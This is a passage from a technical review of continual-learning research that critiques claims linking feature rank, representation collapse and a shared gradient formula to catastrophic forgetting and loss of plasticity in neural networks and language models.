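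The rank of the kernel is an uncertain indicator of damage to the network. *Continual Reinforcement Learning with Neuroevolution* (2026) measured it in agents that moved between small grid rooms of different sizes. For every method, the rank changed with the size of the room, because an agent wandering at random sees fewer distinct views in a larger room. On a simulated running robot, the rank depended mostly on the task. A lower rank can therefore result from the current inputs rather than from damage.

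The same paper gives an example in which plasticity depends on the learning rule. Under a genetic algorithm, which makes random changes to the weights and keeps those that work, the weights grew so large that the usual gradient vanished. The agent still adapted after every change of task because the random changes still altered its behaviour.

### Representation collapse

Zhu and Jin (2026), in *Why Do Neural Networks Forget*, propose that a network forgets because its features collapse into a few directions. With no room left for new features, it has to overwrite old ones. On this view, loss of plasticity causes forgetting.

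They measured the effective rank of the features and weights, which is high when the singular values of a matrix are similar and low when a few dominate. They trained a fully connected network and ConvGRU, a small convolutional network with a recurrent memory, on MNIST, two digits at a time. For CIFAR-100, learned five classes at a time, they used a bidirectional ConvGRU and a larger image network, ResNet-18. They trained each network in three ways: with plain SGD, with replay of up to 2,000 stored examples, and with a penalty for departing from the predictions of an earlier version of itself.

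In the fully connected network with plain SGD, the effective rank of the features fell from about 45 at the second task to about 12 at the fourth, while forgetting rose sharply. ResNet-18 showed a similar pattern. Replay kept the rank up and nearly eliminated forgetting on the digits. Zhu and Jin conclude that this collapse in rank drives forgetting.

Some of their results do not fit this conclusion. ConvGRU had a low feature rank under all three training methods, yet it forgot a lot with plain SGD and almost nothing with replay. In the fully connected network, the penalty on changed predictions greatly reduced forgetting, even though the rank of the early weights fell slightly further than with plain SGD.

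The number of classes in the training data could also explain the correlation. Fully collapsed features for K classes vary in only K − 1 directions. Without replay, the network trains on two digits at a time, which puts little pressure on it to keep more than a few directions. With replay, it must separate all the digits seen so far, which raises the rank and preserves accuracy on earlier digits. Rank and memory would then rise together even if neither affected the other.

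Zhu and Jin did not compare their networks with fresh ones, so they infer loss of plasticity from rank alone, which can be misleading. They describe their finding as a strong relation in some places and as a cause in others, but their experiments support only the relation. A causal test would be to raise the rank without replaying old examples and check whether the network forgets less.

### One formula for language models

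Ren and colleagues, who found that an altered last layer slows later learning in language models, also derive forgetting and loss of plasticity from a single formula. Suppose the model takes one gradient step on a new token u. Let Δ be the resulting change in the log-probability of an existing answer o. With g for the error at the output, φ for the features as a row vector and W for the last layer with one column per token,

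Δ ≈ α [(g_o · g_u)(φ_o · φ_u) + (g_o Wᵀ) K (g_u Wᵀ)ᵀ]

The first term comes from the change in the last layer and the second from the changes in the layers below. K compares how the weights of those layers affect the features of the two examples.

If o and u differ and Δ is negative, learning u weakens the existing answer o, and the model forgets o if it weakens enough. If o and u are the same, Δ is the model's progress on the token it is learning. The second term then depends on gWᵀ, the part of the error that the last layer passes to the layers below. W therefore affects both forgetting and learning, and it keeps changing during training.

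Ren and colleagues divide forgetting into two types. In a collision, a few steps conflict sharply with what the model predicts. They detect these steps by the size of the error, E = ‖g‖². If the model gives the correct token a probability of 0.01 and a wrong one 0.99, E is about 1.96, close to its maximum of 2. In erosion, many weak conflicts push the model in the same direction. For example, a model that should answer multiple-choice questions with a single letter slowly drifts towards opening with a line of reasoning, because its new training examples all begin that way.

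The two types responded to different treatments. Ignoring tokens with an error above 1.5 or 1.8 protected the model's general abilities and changed its score on the new maths task by at most 2.6 points. A threshold of 1.0 badly damaged learning, because it also excluded many ordinary tokens. None of these thresholds did much against erosion, but training the new task in a different answer format from the one in use reduced it, and the model still learned the task.

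The treatment for loss of plasticity was to restore the original last layer. Across models, tasks and stages of training, this helped more when the last layer had come to pass on less of the error. The rank correlation between the benefit and this decline was 0.83, or 0.73 for tasks unlike the training data. The experiment is therefore good evidence that the last layer causes part of the loss of plasticity.

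The shared formula is weaker evidence that the two failures have one cause, because almost any effect of a gradient step on a prediction follows from it. Collisions depend on sharp disagreements at the output, erosion on many similar updates, and loss of plasticity largely on the shape of the last layer, and a treatment for one did not generally treat the others. The formula also describes a single small step of plain gradient descent, whereas both failures build up over thousands of steps, usually with Adam. Ren and colleagues suggest a possible feedback loop, in which a last layer that passes on less of the error does more of the learning itself and so becomes still more specialised. They prove that this can occur, but do not claim that loss of plasticity requires it.
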